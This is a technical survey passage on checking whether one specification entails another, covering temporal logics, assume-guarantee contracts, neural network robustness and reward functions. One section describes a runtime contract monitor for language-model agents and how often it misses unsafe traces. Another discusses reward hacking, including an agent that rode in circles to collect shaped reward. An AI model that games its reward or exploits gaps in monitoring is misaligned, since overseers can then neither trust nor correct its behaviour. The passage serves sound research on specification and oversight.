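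Rotar (2019) cites a 1993 result by Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of TCTL, a temporal logic with time limits over a continuous clock, has a finite model. If the clock counts whole ticks, deadlines can be written without extending the language, and the automata method applies. For example, "an answer within two ticks" is "answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer". But whole ticks change which traces are possible. With one tick per second, "two refunds at different times are at least a second apart" is true of every trace, so every specification entails it. On a continuous clock, two refunds can be half a second apart.

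HyperLTL extends LTL to properties that compare several runs, such as "for any two conversations in which the customers say the same things, the agent pays the same refund". A single conversation can't satisfy or violate this rule, so HyperLTL formulas are evaluated on sets of runs. Finkbeiner and Hahn showed in *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) that the difficulty of checking entailment depends on the quantifiers over runs.

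| Quantifiers over runs | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| only "for all", or only "there is" | PSPACE-complete |
| "there is" followed by "for all" | EXPSPACE-complete (may need exponentially much memory) |
| "for all" followed by "there is" | undecidable |

The rule about equal refunds has only "for all" quantifiers. To compare two such rules, a tool negates the second and combines it with the first. The combined formula can then be written with its "there is" quantifiers first, as in the small-model theorem, so the comparison is decidable. A privacy rule can easily put "for all" before "there is", for example "for every conversation in which the agent used a medical record, there is one with the same replies in which it did not".

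Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2021), in *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete*, determined exactly how hard the general problem is. A later version, *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023), explains that no search can be guaranteed to find a model whenever a HyperLTL formula has one, although such searches exist for many other undecidable problems. Such a search does exist for HyperLTL if one considers only finite sets of traces that each end in a loop.

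The most recent results are for probabilistic specifications. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express the requirement that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01. Its models are Markov chains, systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. In 2019, Rotar wrote that nobody had yet found a decision procedure for PCTL or proved that none exists.

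The undecidability proof for finite models came first. Kučera's 2026 talk *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* dates it to a 2024 conference paper with Miroslav Chodil and a 2026 journal version. The proof translates a simple kind of computer with counters into a formula that has a finite model exactly when the computer passes through only finitely many configurations. An algorithm can decide whether a formula has a model with at most n states, but no algorithm can calculate how large n has to be.

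In April 2024, the preprint *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) announced a proof that PCTL satisfiability is undecidable for models of any size. The result now rests on *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025), which credits the earlier work only with the finite case. Chodil and Kučera prove that the general problem is about as hard as HyperLTL satisfiability, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always". Therefore, no system of proof rules can derive every entailment that holds in PCTL without also deriving false ones.

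Particular comparisons can still be easy. For example, "the probability of failure is at most 0.01" obviously entails "the probability of failure is at most 0.05". Chodil and Kučera also list restricted versions of PCTL that are decidable. One allows only conditions on whether a probability equals 0 or 1, as in "the agent almost surely answers". In another, the truth of a formula depends only on a bounded number of steps from the start. If such a formula has a model, it has one of bounded size, so the search for a model can stop at that bound. A rule about the risk of failure within an agent's first 16 tool calls could be of this kind.

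## Comparing specifications that make assumptions

Many specifications require something only under a condition. A payment service must reply quickly if the amount is small, and an image classifier should keep its answer if the image changes only slightly. Such specifications have the form "if the input or environment is in A, the behaviour is in G". One of them entails another if its A is at least as broad and its G is at least as narrow.

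### Contracts and refinement

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A describes what the environment must do and the guarantee G describes what a component does in return. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer popularised contracts made of preconditions and postconditions, and extends it to products such as cars, whose parts come from suppliers that work separately. In the paper's general theory, a contract stands for the set of components that implement it and the set of environments in which those components may run. One contract refines another if a component built for the first can replace a component built for the second.

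A component implements (A, G) when each of its behaviours either lies outside A or belongs to G, so the contract demands nothing outside A. Saturation writes this into the guarantee by replacing G with

G′ = ¬A ∨ G

The saturated contract has the same implementations and the same environments as the original. C2 refines C1 when two entailments hold:

1. A1 entails A2, so C2 assumes no more than C1.
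2. G2′ entails G1′, so C2, once saturated, guarantees no less than C1.

Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that, under this definition, C2 refines C1 exactly when every component that implements C2 also implements C1 and every environment that C1 admits is also admitted by C2. Their theory treats a component as a set of behaviours, so the largest component that implements C2 is G2′, and it implements C1 only if G2′ lies inside G1′. Similarly, the largest environment that C1 admits is A1, and C2 admits it only if A1 lies inside A2.

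### Three contracts for a payment service

Let a be the amount of a refund request and t the number of seconds until the service replies.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Saturated guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | a ≤ 100 | t ≤ 2 | a > 100 ∨ t ≤ 2 |
| C2 | a ≤ 200 | t ≤ 1 | a > 200 ∨ t ≤ 1 |
| C3 | a ≤ 50 | t ≤ 1 | a > 50 ∨ t ≤ 1 |

C2 refines C1. The first entailment holds because any amount up to 100 is also up to 200. The second holds because any request that satisfies C2's saturated guarantee also satisfies C1's: either its amount is above 200, and therefore above 100, or the reply came within 1 second, and therefore within 2.

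C3 does not refine C1, even though it requires a faster reply, so comparing only their time limits would wrongly suggest that C3 can replace C1. A request for 80 satisfies C1's assumption but not C3's. A service built for C3 may therefore take ten seconds to answer it, which satisfies C3 but violates C1.

Comparing unsaturated guarantees can also go wrong in the other direction. Let C4 assume amounts up to 200 and guarantee a reply within 2 seconds for amounts up to 100 and within 5 seconds for larger ones. A service built for C4 can replace one built for C1, since C1 says nothing about amounts above 100. But C4's guarantee allows a reply after 4 seconds to a request for 150, and C1's unsaturated guarantee, t ≤ 2, does not. Saturation removes this false counterexample. (The separate comparison of postconditions for |x| failed for the same reason.)

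In these examples the two entailments hold or fail together, as they usually do. If A1 allows a request that A2 doesn't, the first entailment fails, and if some reply to that request would violate G1, that reply is a counterexample to the second entailment too. The first entailment can fail alone only when C1 allows a request but guarantees nothing about the reply. Suppose C5 assumes amounts up to 100 and guarantees a reply within 1 second for amounts up to 50. C5 and C3 have the same saturated guarantee, so the same services implement both. But a client who sends a request for 80 meets C5's assumption and violates C3's, so C3 does not refine C5. Researchers who read a contract as an "if … then" formula ignore this difference, but it matters when the contract is also used to decide which party is at fault.

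One contract can also refine another trivially. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if some component implements it and compatible if some environment satisfies its assumption. An inconsistent contract refines every contract, and every contract refines an incompatible one. Before relying on a result that a replacement contract refines the original, one should therefore check that the replacement is consistent and the original is compatible.

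### Contracts for language-model agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, which applies contracts to the tool calls of language-model agents. Its contracts are written in finite-trace temporal logic over a fixed list of tests, such as "the agent calls this tool" or "the caller holds this permission". The assumption may use only tests whose results the environment decides, including tests of tool results and user input. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit.

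ContrAgent turns each contract into automata that can block a tool call before it runs or score a recorded trace afterwards. When somebody assembles a library of contracts, it performs these analyses:

- Consistency: does any trace satisfy the saturated guarantee?
- Compatibility: does any trace satisfy the assumption?
- Conflict: can all the assumptions and guarantees in the library hold together? If not, the tool finds every minimal set of contracts that clash, and reports a conflict when the assumptions in that set can hold together.

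The condition on assumptions prevents false reports of conflict. A contract for verified orders and one for unverified orders may require opposite things of the agent, but they never apply at the same time.

None of these analyses determines whether one contract is stronger than another. Xiao and colleagues describe their formulation as a first step toward composing and refining agent contracts, and leave refinement across agents to future work. ContrAgent can export a library to CHASE, an older tool for analysing contracts at design time, but the paper's four benchmarks test supervision rather than comparison of contracts.

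Refinement comes down to two entailments in a logic where entailment is decidable, so the comparison would need little new theory, but it would need the right background facts. Suppose an update lowers a refund limit from 42 to 40 dollars. ContrAgent treats "amount ≤ 40" and "amount ≤ 42" as separate propositions and adds the arithmetic relations between them as background facts. Without the fact that the first implies the second, a refinement check would return an impossible counterexample, a refund that is at most 40 dollars but not at most 42.

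The consistency test is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that a trace exist. The rule from the previous section about a manager's later approval would pass it.

Runtime supervision can still provide evidence that an agent meets its own contract. SOPBench tests customer-service agents in seven domains on tasks that the written procedure permits and tasks that it forbids. Without the procedure in its prompt, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld the action on 32% of the forbidden tasks. With ContrAgent blocking its calls, this rose to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%.

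This evidence has limits. A monitor can block a forbidden call but cannot force the agent to make a required one. For the rule "every refund eventually gets a confirmation", ContrAgent reminds the agent to send the confirmation and records a failure if the session ends without one. The library also flagged only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe traces that Xiao and colleagues replayed from the same benchmark. They attribute the shortfall to gaps in what the contracts cover, since correcting the most influential test raised the figure by 0.3 percentage points.

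Other agent contracts are not formal enough to compare in this way. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives each contract a version number and numbered rules, and blocks a release unless the agent passes repeated trials of scenarios derived from those rules. The method offers no proofs. Part of each verdict comes from a language model that grades the agent's behaviour, so there is no formula for a solver to compare. Passing the trials for a new version shows how the agent handled those scenarios, but not whether the new contract refines the old one.

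### Refining temporal contracts

Tools for temporal contracts outside AI have checked refinement for years. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) lists OCRA, AGREE and CHASE. A designer gives these tools both contracts, or a system's contract and the contracts of its parts. Narter and colleagues instead want to calculate the missing contract, for specifications in the GR(1) form described in the previous section.

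Their example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor commands a speed u, and the vehicle's contract guarantees that its speed v one second later lies within 0.5 metres per second of u. The target is v ≤ d − 1, where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres, so that a gap of at least 1 metre remains after one second at speed v. The supervisor does not control v directly, so its contract should not mention v. It needs a condition on u that guarantees the target for every speed the vehicle may choose:

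∀v (u − 0.5 ≤ v ≤ u + 0.5 → v ≤ d − 1)

The worst case is v = u + 0.5, so the condition is u ≤ d − 1.5.

This calculation is part of an operation called the quotient. Given a target contract and the contract of an existing component, the quotient is the weakest contract for the missing component. A supervisor's contract composed with the vehicle's refines the target exactly when the supervisor's contract refines the quotient. Checking the whole system against the target therefore only requires comparing the supervisor's contract with the quotient.

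Eliminating a variable from a temporal formula can produce a condition that the GR(1) form cannot express. Narter and colleagues therefore accept a result that is safe but may be stricter than necessary. Their refinement check is also sound but incomplete. A result of "true" establishes the refinement, but the check can also return "false" when the refinement holds.

Refinement between several contracts and a global one has a further difficulty, which is circular assumptions. Suppose two agents share a budget.

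- Agent X spends at most 500 if agent Y spends at most 500.
- Agent Y spends at most 500 if agent X spends at most 500.

If both agents spend 900, both have kept their contracts, because each agent's assumption was false. So the two contracts together do not refine "both agents spend at most 500".

Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, determine exactly when this can happen. They divide a network into groups, and each group's contract contains local requirements on its own members and assumptions about its neighbours. The local contracts together refine the conjunction of all the local requirements exactly when two conditions hold:

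1. Each agent's local requirement entails everything that other groups assume about that agent.
2. The dependencies contain no cycle. Group C depends on group D if some possible behaviour of D would violate an assumption of C.

The budget contracts meet the first condition but not the second. Removing X's assumption, so that X must spend at most 500 whatever Y does, breaks the cycle. Putting both agents into one group also breaks it, because the group has no outside neighbour to make assumptions about. The theorem requires that each local requirement concern one agent's behaviour and that the agents' behaviours can occur in any combination, so it does not cover, for example, a joint limit of 1,000 on total spending.

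All these definitions compare traces, so they can reject a replacement that open implication would accept, such as replacing S2 with S1 in the second arbiter example of the previous section.

### Properties of neural networks

Specifications for neural networks usually have the same form, with the input in place of the environment. A network is a function f from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. Compare

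S1: inputs in P give outputs in Q

S2: inputs in P2 give outputs in Q2

If f may be any function from X to Y, then S1 entails S2 exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. P2 ⊆ P and Q ⊆ Q2.
2. P2 is empty, so S2 concerns no input.
3. Q2 contains every possible output, so no function can violate S2.
4. Q is empty and P is not, so no function can satisfy S1.

Each condition is sufficient. Under condition 1, for instance, any input in P2 is also in P, so its output is in Q and therefore in Q2.

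For the converse, suppose none of the conditions holds. Then P2 contains some input, and some output y lies outside Q2. Condition 1 can fail in two ways, and each gives a counterexample.

- If P2 is not inside P, choose an input x in P2 but not in P. Let f(x) = y, and let f send every other input to some fixed element of Q. (If Q is empty, then P is empty too, because condition 4 fails, and the other outputs can be anything.) This f satisfies S1, which says nothing about x, and violates S2.
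- If P2 is inside P but Q is not inside Q2, choose an output z in Q but not in Q2, and let f send every input to z. This f satisfies S1 and violates S2, because P2 is not empty.

Apart from the trivial cases, this is contract refinement again. Saturation is unnecessary because Q is the same set of outputs for every input.

Engineers often verify a network one region at a time, and several properties can entail something that none of them entails alone. Suppose the output is at most 5 on [0, 1] and at most 4 on [1, 2]. Then it is at most 5 on [0.5, 1.5], although neither region contains that interval. For such combinations, the test goes input by input. The properties that apply to an input leave a certain set of permitted outputs, and for every input in P2 this set must lie inside Q2. (If the properties leave no permitted output for some input, no function satisfies them all, and they entail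 everything.)

### Functions that cannot change too quickly

The theorem allows discontinuous functions. A function whose output is at most 5 on [0, 1] could still return a million at 1.01. Networks with the usual layers are continuous, and a bound on how fast their output can change makes more entailments true.

A function has Lipschitz constant 2 if its output never changes by more than twice the change in its input:

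|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 2 × |x − y|

Take two properties of such a function on the real numbers:

S1: inputs in [0, 1] give outputs of at most 5

S2: inputs in [0, 1.5] give outputs of at most 6

S1 does not entail S2 over all functions, since [0, 1.5] is not inside [0, 1], but it does over functions with Lipschitz constant 2. An input x between 1 and 1.5 is at most 0.5 from 1, so f(x) is at most f(1) + 2 × 0.5, which is at most 6.

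The limit of 6 cannot be lower, because the function that returns 5 up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 2 satisfies S1 and reaches 6 at x = 1.5. More generally, if the output is at most c on a nonempty set P and the Lipschitz constant is L, the tightest upper bound at any other input is c plus L times the distance from that input to P.

Here K is the collection of functions with Lipschitz constant 2, and the entailment applies to a particular network only if the network belongs to K. A proof that the network's constant is at most 1.7 would be enough, because the definition sets only an upper limit. If the true constant were 3, the output could reach 6.5. (Rounding in floating-point arithmetic can also break the bound slightly.)

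The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to calculate, so tools use upper bounds. A common one is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. This product is never below the true constant but can be far above it. For example, a network that computes max(0, 10x) twice and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs 0, so its true constant is 0. Its first layer can stretch distances by 10√2 and its second by √2, which gives a bound of 20. An engineer who knows that the output is at most 5 on [0, 1] can use this bound to conclude only that it is at most 15 on [0, 1.5].

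### Robustness in different norms

Two robustness properties of an image classifier may use different measures of the distance between images. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single value, so people speak of per-pixel changes, although a colour pixel has three values.

A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take these properties of a classifier:

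S1: every image within Euclidean distance 0.435 gets the same class as the original

S2: every image in which no value changes by more than 2/255 gets the same class as the original

Both require the same output, so S1 entails S2 if every image that S2 covers is also within Euclidean distance 0.435. If each value changes by at most 2/255, the sum of the squared changes is at most 3,072 × (2/255)². The Euclidean distance is therefore at most

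√3,072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.4347

This is just below 0.435, so the entailment holds.

Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker guarantee. If we know only that the classifier tolerates changes of up to 2/255 per value, we can conclude that it tolerates changes up to a Euclidean distance of 2/255, or about 0.008. A slightly longer change could fall entirely on one value and exceed the per-value limit. The table gives the conversions for images with n values, including those for the sum norm, which adds the sizes of all the changes.

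| Known radius r | Euclidean radius it entails | Maximum-norm radius it entails | Sum-norm radius it entails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | r | r/√n | r |
| Maximum norm | r | r | r |
| Sum norm | r/√n | r/n | r |

For arbitrary classifiers, these conversions cannot be improved unless limits on the pixel values prevent the necessary changes. Those limits do not help with S1, because every value has room to move by 3/255 in at least one direction. Changing every value by that amount produces an image at a Euclidean distance of about 0.652, and some classifier satisfies S1 but changes its answer on that image.

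Researchers in certified robustness have used this conversion to compare methods built for different norms. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published an analysis of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the most common answer and certifies a Euclidean radius. Later that year, Yair Carmon and colleagues and, separately, Hadi Salman and colleagues converted certificates of radius 0.435 on small photographs into certificates for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. This let them compare smoothing with methods designed for per-pixel changes, and smoothing did well. Like the originals, the converted certificates apply to the majority vote, not to the underlying network on its own, and they hold with high probability rather than certainty because the method estimates the vote from samples.

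The conversion becomes less useful as images grow. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so robustness within a Euclidean radius of 0.435 entails robustness only to changes of up to about 0.0011 per value. The smallest possible change to a value in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the entailed property covers only the original image and every classifier satisfies it.

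## Comparing reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a developer often specifies the desired behaviour with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the system takes. The system learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function scores behaviours without classing them as acceptable or unacceptable, so checking entailment requires a rule for when a policy satisfies a reward function. The usual rule is that a policy satisfies a reward function R if it is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward under R. R1 then entails R2 when every policy that is optimal for R1 is also optimal for R2.

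The models here are policies, and the value of a policy depends on its environment. The comparison therefore requires a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

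### A delivery robot

A robot can take a parcel from a depot to a customer through either of two corridors. The short one takes 3 steps, with probability p of a collision on the way. The long one takes 5 steps and has no collisions. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

- R1 pays 10 for the delivery and charges 1 per step.
- R2 does the same and also charges 20 per collision.

| Route | R1 | R2 | R2 at p = 0.05 | R2 at p = 0.1 | R2 at p = 0.2 |
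|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 7 | 7 − 20p | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| long | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The short route is always best under R1. If p is below 0.1, it is also best under R2, so each reward entails the other. If p is above 0.1, only the long route is optimal under R2, so neither entails the other. If p is exactly 0.1, both routes are optimal under R2, so R1 entails R2 but R2 does not entail R1. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same asymmetry between two decision problems, one with a single optimal policy and one with two. Solving the first always gives a policy that is optimal for both, but solving the second may not.

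At p = 0.2, R2 is not a stronger specification than R1, even though it is R1 with an added penalty. The penalty changes the trade-off, so the optimal policy for R2 takes two extra steps to avoid collisions and is no longer optimal for R1. By contrast, adding a condition to a rule with "and" can only shrink the rule's model class.

As with the exchange rate in the refund rules, a range for p settles the question if the whole range is above or below 0.1.

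### The state-by-state test

Most decision processes have many states, and the robot chooses an action in each. If the process is finite and its probabilities are known, the test has three steps.

1. For each reward, compute the optimal action values Q*(s, a). This is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
2. For each state s, let O1(s) be the set of actions with the highest value under R1, and O2(s) the same for R2.
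3. Answer "yes" if O1(s) ⊆ O2(s) in every state, and "no" otherwise.

The test is exact if "optimal" means optimal from every state. The proof uses the fact that, for γ below 1, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes only best actions in every state. If a policy takes only best actions, the optimal values solve the equations that define the policy's values. Those equations have only one solution, so the policy achieves the optimal values. If the policy sometimes takes a worse action in state s, its value in s is an average of numbers that are at most the optimal value, and at least one of them is lower, so its value in s is below optimal.

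If the test returns "yes", any policy that is optimal for R1 is also optimal for R2, because it takes only actions in O1(s), which are also in O2(s). Suppose instead that some state s has an action a in O1(s) but not in O2(s). A policy that chooses a in s and any best action for R1 in every other state is then optimal for R1 but not for R2, so it is a counterexample.

Without a discount, the proof requires every policy to finish eventually. If waiting carried no penalty, it would always be one of the best actions, because the robot could still deliver the parcel afterwards, but a robot that always waited would never deliver it.

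The test can be too strict when only one starting state matters. Suppose a junction lies one step along the long corridor. From there the robot can continue for 4 more steps, or cut through a workshop in 3 steps with a collision probability of 0.5. At the junction, the workshop is better under R1 (7 against 6) and the corridor is better under R2 (6 against −3), so the test returns "no". But at p = 0.05, a robot that starts in the depot and is optimal for R1 takes the short corridor, so it never reaches the junction.

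For a fixed starting state, step 3 should cover only the states the robot can reach from there by taking best actions for R1. This version is also exact, because a policy is optimal from the start if and only if it takes best actions in every state it can visit. Step 1 must still include the other states, since a large bonus in the workshop under R2 would make the short corridor a mistake. If somebody changes the robot's battery at the junction and restarts it there, the junction also becomes a starting state.

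### Rewards that agree in every environment

Developers often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, and want to know that the optimal policies will stay the same. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) use a bicycle example to show how they can change. Each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the developer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward yields 2 and a move back yields −1. Going round in circles then yields more reward in the long run than reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their learning agent did this, riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

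Potential-based shaping prevents it. The developer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the bicycle, with potentials 3 apart and no discount, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3, so circling gains nothing. In general, the terms added over an infinite run are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

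If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy therefore loses the same amount from a given starting state, whatever the transition probabilities, so their ranking stays the same. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace this result to Porteus in 1975. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved it again and added a converse.

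Conversely, if a term F is not potential-based, adding it changes the optimal policies for some reward function and some transition probabilities, but not necessarily for all of them. The collision penalty changes the robot's choice at p = 0.2, so it cannot be potential-based, but at p = 0.05 it changes nothing at the depot. Doubling a reward function also adds a term that is usually not potential-based. This never changes the optimal policies of that reward function, but adding the same term to another could.

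Knowing a little about the environment does not much widen the choice of terms that can safely be added to a reward function. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider a developer who knows that some transitions are impossible, for instance that a robot on a grid cannot jump to a distant square. They prove that potential-based terms are still the only safe ones if, whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

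Knowing the transition probabilities exactly allows many more changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that R1 and R2 then have the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ on the states satisfies

E[R2(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions in O1(s). Here E is the average over the next state s′. Any such Ψ gives the optimal values under R2, so this is the state-by-state test with "equal to" in place of "included in". For one-way entailment, it is enough that equality holds for all the actions in O1(s), whether or not it holds for others. This gives a shortcut. One can take any optimal policy for R1, compute its values under R2, and use them as Ψ, without solving R2 separately.

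The extra freedom disappears when the environment changes. Let R3 be R1 with a fixed penalty of 1 for using the short corridor and 10 for using the workshop. At p = 0.05, these penalties equal the average collision penalties under R2, so R2 and R3 have the same optimal policies. If the corridor becomes busier and p rises to 0.2, the short route is still worth 6 under R3 but only 3 under R2, so the two rewards no longer match. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that matches the true one on average in the first can have any average in the second. Developers who learn a reward function in a simulator and use it on a real robot face this problem.

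*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) compares environments rather than reward functions. It defines two sets of transition probabilities as equivalent if they give the same optimal actions for every reward function of a given kind. For rewards of that kind, the state-by-state test always gives the same answer in equivalent environments.

### Nearly optimal policies

The entailment concerns only optimal policies, and training rarely produces an exactly optimal one. The workshop example shows that the entailment may imply little about suboptimal policies. At p = 0.05, a robot that starts in the depot has three routes.

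| Route | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| short corridor | 7 | 6 |
| workshop | 6 | −4 |
| long corridor | 5 | 5 |

The short corridor is best under both rewards, so each entails the other for this starting state. But a robot that has learned to go through the workshop scores 1 below the optimum under R1 and 10 below it under R2.

Showing that R1 and R2 have the same optimal policies is not enough to guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for one is nearly optimal for the other. If the values of every policy under R1 and R2 differ by at most δ, then a policy within ε of the optimum for R1 is within ε + 2δ of the optimum for R2, because the policy's own value may be δ lower under R2 and the optimum may be δ higher. In the table δ is 10, so the bound is useless. Potential-based shaping gives a much better guarantee because it shifts the values of all policies from a given state by the same amount,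 which leaves the differences between them unchanged, as Klassen points out.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, seek a guarantee that holds throughout training. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if some policy in the set scores higher than another under one reward but lower under the other. R1 and R2 are hackable at p = 0.05 because a robot that switches from the long corridor to the workshop gains 1 under R1 and loses 9 under R2.

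Whether two reward functions are hackable does not determine whether one entails the other, nor does entailment determine hackability, as the paper's example of a cleaning robot shows. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| True reward per room | Proxy used in training | Does the proxy entail the true reward? | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | no |
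| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | no | yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |

In the first row, a robot that skips the kitchen is optimal for the proxy but not for the true reward, so the entailment fails. Yet no change that improves the proxy score lowers the true one. In the last row, cleaning all three rooms is the only optimum for both rewards, so each entails the other. But the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward ranks it below (2.5 against 3).

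The cleaning robot has only eight policies, but when policies may be random, almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stationary policies, meaning those that depend only on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has a direction in which its value rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other.

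Small changes of this kind also exist among nearly optimal policies, so restricting attention to policies within some ε of the optimum does not help, however small ε is. The paper acknowledges that this standard may be too strict. It counts even the slightest reversal, and a hackable pair need not lead to bad behaviour in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). It uses a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy. With R1 as the proxy, R2 as the true reward and the long corridor as the reference, R1 is hackable at p = 0.2, where its optimal policy scores 3 on R2 against the reference's 5, but not at p = 0.05, where it scores 6 against 5. Like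 entailment, this definition tests only the proxy's optimal policy, so at p = 0.05 it misses the workshop.

### Rules that no reward expresses

Suppose the robot must also return to the depot, and the rule is that it uses the same corridor both ways. If the state at the customer's door does not record which corridor the robot took, no Markov reward makes all and only the policies that follow this rule optimal. If "short both ways" and "long both ways" are both optimal, then either corridor is an optimal choice on each leg, so "short out, long back", which breaks the rule, is optimal too.

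*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this kind of example, along with "always move in the same direction" on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states that, in general, a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward function exactly when one can describe it by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. The state-by-state test works for the same reason.

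A developer can often get round the limit by adding information to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that this can resolve examples like the two corridors, where the state would record the outward route. A reward can also entail a rule that it cannot express. If a reward makes only "short both ways" optimal, every optimal policy obeys the corridor rule, although the reward forbids the long corridor unnecessarily. But no reward in a finite process with a discount entails "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability", because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

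Replacing optimality with a threshold makes some other rules expressible, such as "use the long corridor at least once". Three of the four combinations satisfy this rule, and any reward that makes all three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. But if the reward is 1 for each leg through the long corridor, only those three have a total of at least 1. Even a threshold cannot express the same-corridor rule. Without a discount, the values of "short both ways" and "long both ways" add up to the same total as those of the two mixed trips, so the first two cannot both be higher than both of the others.

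Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether some reward makes exactly a given set of policies optimal, and constructs one if it exists. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no such reward. The more the policies in a set differed, the less often a suitable reward existed. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

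## Reading a yes, a no and no answer

A tool that compares two specifications returns "yes", "no" with a counterexample, or no answer. A "yes" comes with no model to inspect, so finding out how informative it is takes a few more queries.

### Testing a "yes"

A contradiction entails everything, so the first test is whether any model satisfies both S1 and the background theory T. That test alone is too weak for rules of the form "if the agent issues a refund, then …", because an agent that never issues a refund satisfies them all.

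In the refund rules, S1 allows refunds of at most 50 on verified orders and S2 allows refunds of at most 100. Suppose T includes the fact that the payment tool has a minimum payout of 60. T and S1 together still have models, but none contains a refund, so S1 entails S2 and would also entail a cap of one cent. Four extra searches can rule out such cases.

| Search for a model of | If there is none |
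|---|---|
| T | the background theory contradicts itself |
| T and S1 | S1 entails every specification |
| T and "not S2" | T entails S2 without any help from S1 |
| T and S1 and "the agent issues a refund" | S1 allows no refunds, so every rule about refunds follows |

When a search succeeds, it returns an example that a person can read, such as a refund of 30 on a verified order.

The last row of the table is a test for vacuity. A system satisfies a specification vacuously if some part of the specification plays no role in the result. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, extend the idea to specifications without a system. A specification is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a simpler version of itself, in which some part could be replaced by anything at all. Their example has two clauses:

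G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

The first clause requires an eventual grant whenever the system is busy, and the second requires one whenever it is not. Together they are equivalent to GF grant, which means there is always another grant to come, so the value of "busy" makes no difference.

A tool can detect this with one more entailment check. It replaces "busy" with a new symbol x, unconnected to the rest, and tests whether the original entails the altered version. A counterexample would need a step after which no grant ever comes, and the original rules that out whether or not the system is busy. The check therefore returns "yes", which shows that "busy" is superfluous. For a given part of a temporal formula, this test is PSPACE-complete, like entailment itself.

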